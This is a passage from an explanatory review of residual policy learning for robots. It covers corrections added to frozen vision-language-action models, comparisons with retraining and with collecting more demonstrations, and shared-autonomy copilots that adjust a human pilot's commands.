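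Guo and colleagues applied their method to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They are usually large and can attempt many tasks, so retraining one at each workplace is especially unattractive.

Guo and colleagues tested a residual on a real robot arm that had to insert three types of plug into a power strip. The base, trained on five hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. After two hours of human takeovers, the base with the residual succeeded in 16. The residual updated after each takeover, so the operator could see the effect while still correcting the robot. Guo and colleagues also used the method in two robot competitions, folding clothes and placing thermal pads, and won both.

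Some general-purpose models output text or occasional target positions, so there is no stream of actions to correct. For these models, Guo and colleagues write the robot's position before and after a human takeover into the next prompt. In simulation, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at attaching a camera to a tripod from 0 to 50 per cent. The method uses human guidance, as the other experiments do, but it corrects the model's input instead of adding a correction to its output.

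There is less evidence for reward-trained residuals on these models. *Res-HIL* describes a concurrent method, HiL-ResRL, that adds force measurements and lets a person's correction temporarily replace the learned one. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes a bounded residual for OpenVLA, a model with downloadable weights, on an industrial arm. The base put a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials, and 8 of the 22 failures came from not centring the gripper over the cube. A small correction could plausibly fix those 8, but the researchers have not yet trained the residual.

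### Is retraining the base better?

Retraining the base can change anything it does, including its overall plan, but can also destroy useful behaviour. When Alakuijala and colleagues retrained their whole image-based network, success fell to almost zero because the policy shared its visual features with an untrained critic, which ruined them. Freezing the visual layers avoided the collapse, but the retrained policy still failed to beat the original in most tasks.

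Yuan and colleagues also had little success with retraining, although they trained only a small set of added weights to make it less demanding. A diffusion policy normally learns from examples of correct actions, which trial and error does not provide. If it predicts 16 actions and the robot executes only 8, the reward gives no information about how the other 8 should have changed. Retraining began to work when they shortened the tasks.

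In Guo and colleagues' plug experiment, retraining on the same two hours of takeovers succeeded in 6 of 30 trials, compared with 16 for the residual. HIL-SERL succeeded once, but it had a perfect score on the easy peg in *Res-HIL*, which shows how much a method's results can vary with the task and set-up.

Other results favour retraining, or at least weaken the case against it. Dodeja and colleagues compared their residual with DPPO, a method designed for retraining diffusion policies. DPPO improved slowly but steadily, without the residual's early dip, and the two performed about equally well on the square-nut task. Many of the weaker retraining results come from general-purpose algorithms that did not suit the base, so the researchers had to adapt them.

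Collecting more demonstrations is another alternative. In *Res-HIL*, increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 100 raised the base's success rate by 22 to 48 percentage points. Collecting 100 took 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as training the residual with a person watching. The residual still gave a higher success rate on every task, but by only 8 points on each version of the cable task.

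If the base stays frozen, the robot also has to keep running both networks. Ankile and colleagues suggest training the base to copy the combined policy, after which another residual could be added. A similar transfer in the ResiP work lost much of the improvement. The combined policy attached the table leg in 98 per cent of trials, but a new diffusion policy trained on 100,000 of its successes succeeded in only about 80 per cent.

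### When a person is the base

In shared autonomy, a person and a program control the same machine. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, treat a pilot's command as the base action and train a "copilot" to correct it. The pilot's behavior can't be held fixed, and the copilot has to help without knowing exactly where the pilot wants to go.

They give it a reward for things that matter whatever the goal, mainly not crashing, and look for the policy that solves

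minimise E‖r‖ subject to J ≥ d

where ‖r‖ is the size of the correction, J is the expected return from this general reward, and d is the lowest acceptable return. The multiplier method sets the balance between the two, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

Suppose the machine in the running example is at x = 0.1 with no push, there is a wall at −0.2, and the pilot commands −0.5, which would make the machine hit the wall. A correction of +0.5 would prevent the collision by cancelling the command entirely. The copilot should instead learn a correction just above +0.2, because this also prevents the collision but lets the pilot move most of the way.

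The copilot observes the pilot's command before choosing its correction, so it works much like a safety filter. It needs no model of the machine, unlike filters that guarantee safety. But its constraint applies only to the average return, so individual flights can still crash.

Training took 100 million steps, far too many for a person to fly. Schaff and Walter recorded 9 people landing a simulated spacecraft and 14 flying a simulated drone to a target. They trained a network to imitate each person and used these networks as pilots during training. The table shows how the resulting copilots affected three simulated pilots, one of which often repeated its last command while another often chose at random. Each cell gives the percentage without and with the copilot:

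| Task and pilot | Success | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, repeats commands | 38.9 / 62.4 | 56.7 / 29.3 |
| Spacecraft, random commands | 19.9 / 60.2 | 79.4 / 16.1 |
| Spacecraft, imitates people | 0.3 / 0.3 | 99.6 / 1.5 |
| Drone, repeats commands | 67.6 / 68.6 | 23.4 / 20.0 |
| Drone, random commands | 77.2 / 86.8 | 21.2 / 0.2 |
| Drone, imitates people | 1.8 / 0.3 | 90.0 / 0.1 |

The copilot could keep a very poor pilot from crashing but could not take that pilot to the target, as one would expect from the copilot's reward. Another copilot, trained with the drone pilot that repeated its commands, cut that pilot's crashes from 23.4 to 0.8 per cent, but it stabilised the drone so strongly that success fell from 67.6 to 6.0 per cent.

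Schaff and Walter then tested the copilots with real people, 16 for each vehicle, who did not know whether the copilot was active. With the copilot, participants landed the spacecraft in about 90 per cent of attempts, and every participant improved significantly. They also did better at flying it to a floating target, a task the copilot had never trained on. With the drone, 11 of the 16 crashed significantly less often, but only 7 reached the target significantly more often. The copilot often overrode participants' commands in order to keep the drone level, and some flights ran out of time.

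The people who use a copilot may differ from those it trained with, and they may change how they fly once it starts helping, whereas a frozen imitation policy does not adapt to the copilot. Schaff and Walter regard the need for a realistic pilot model during training as a main limitation of the method.
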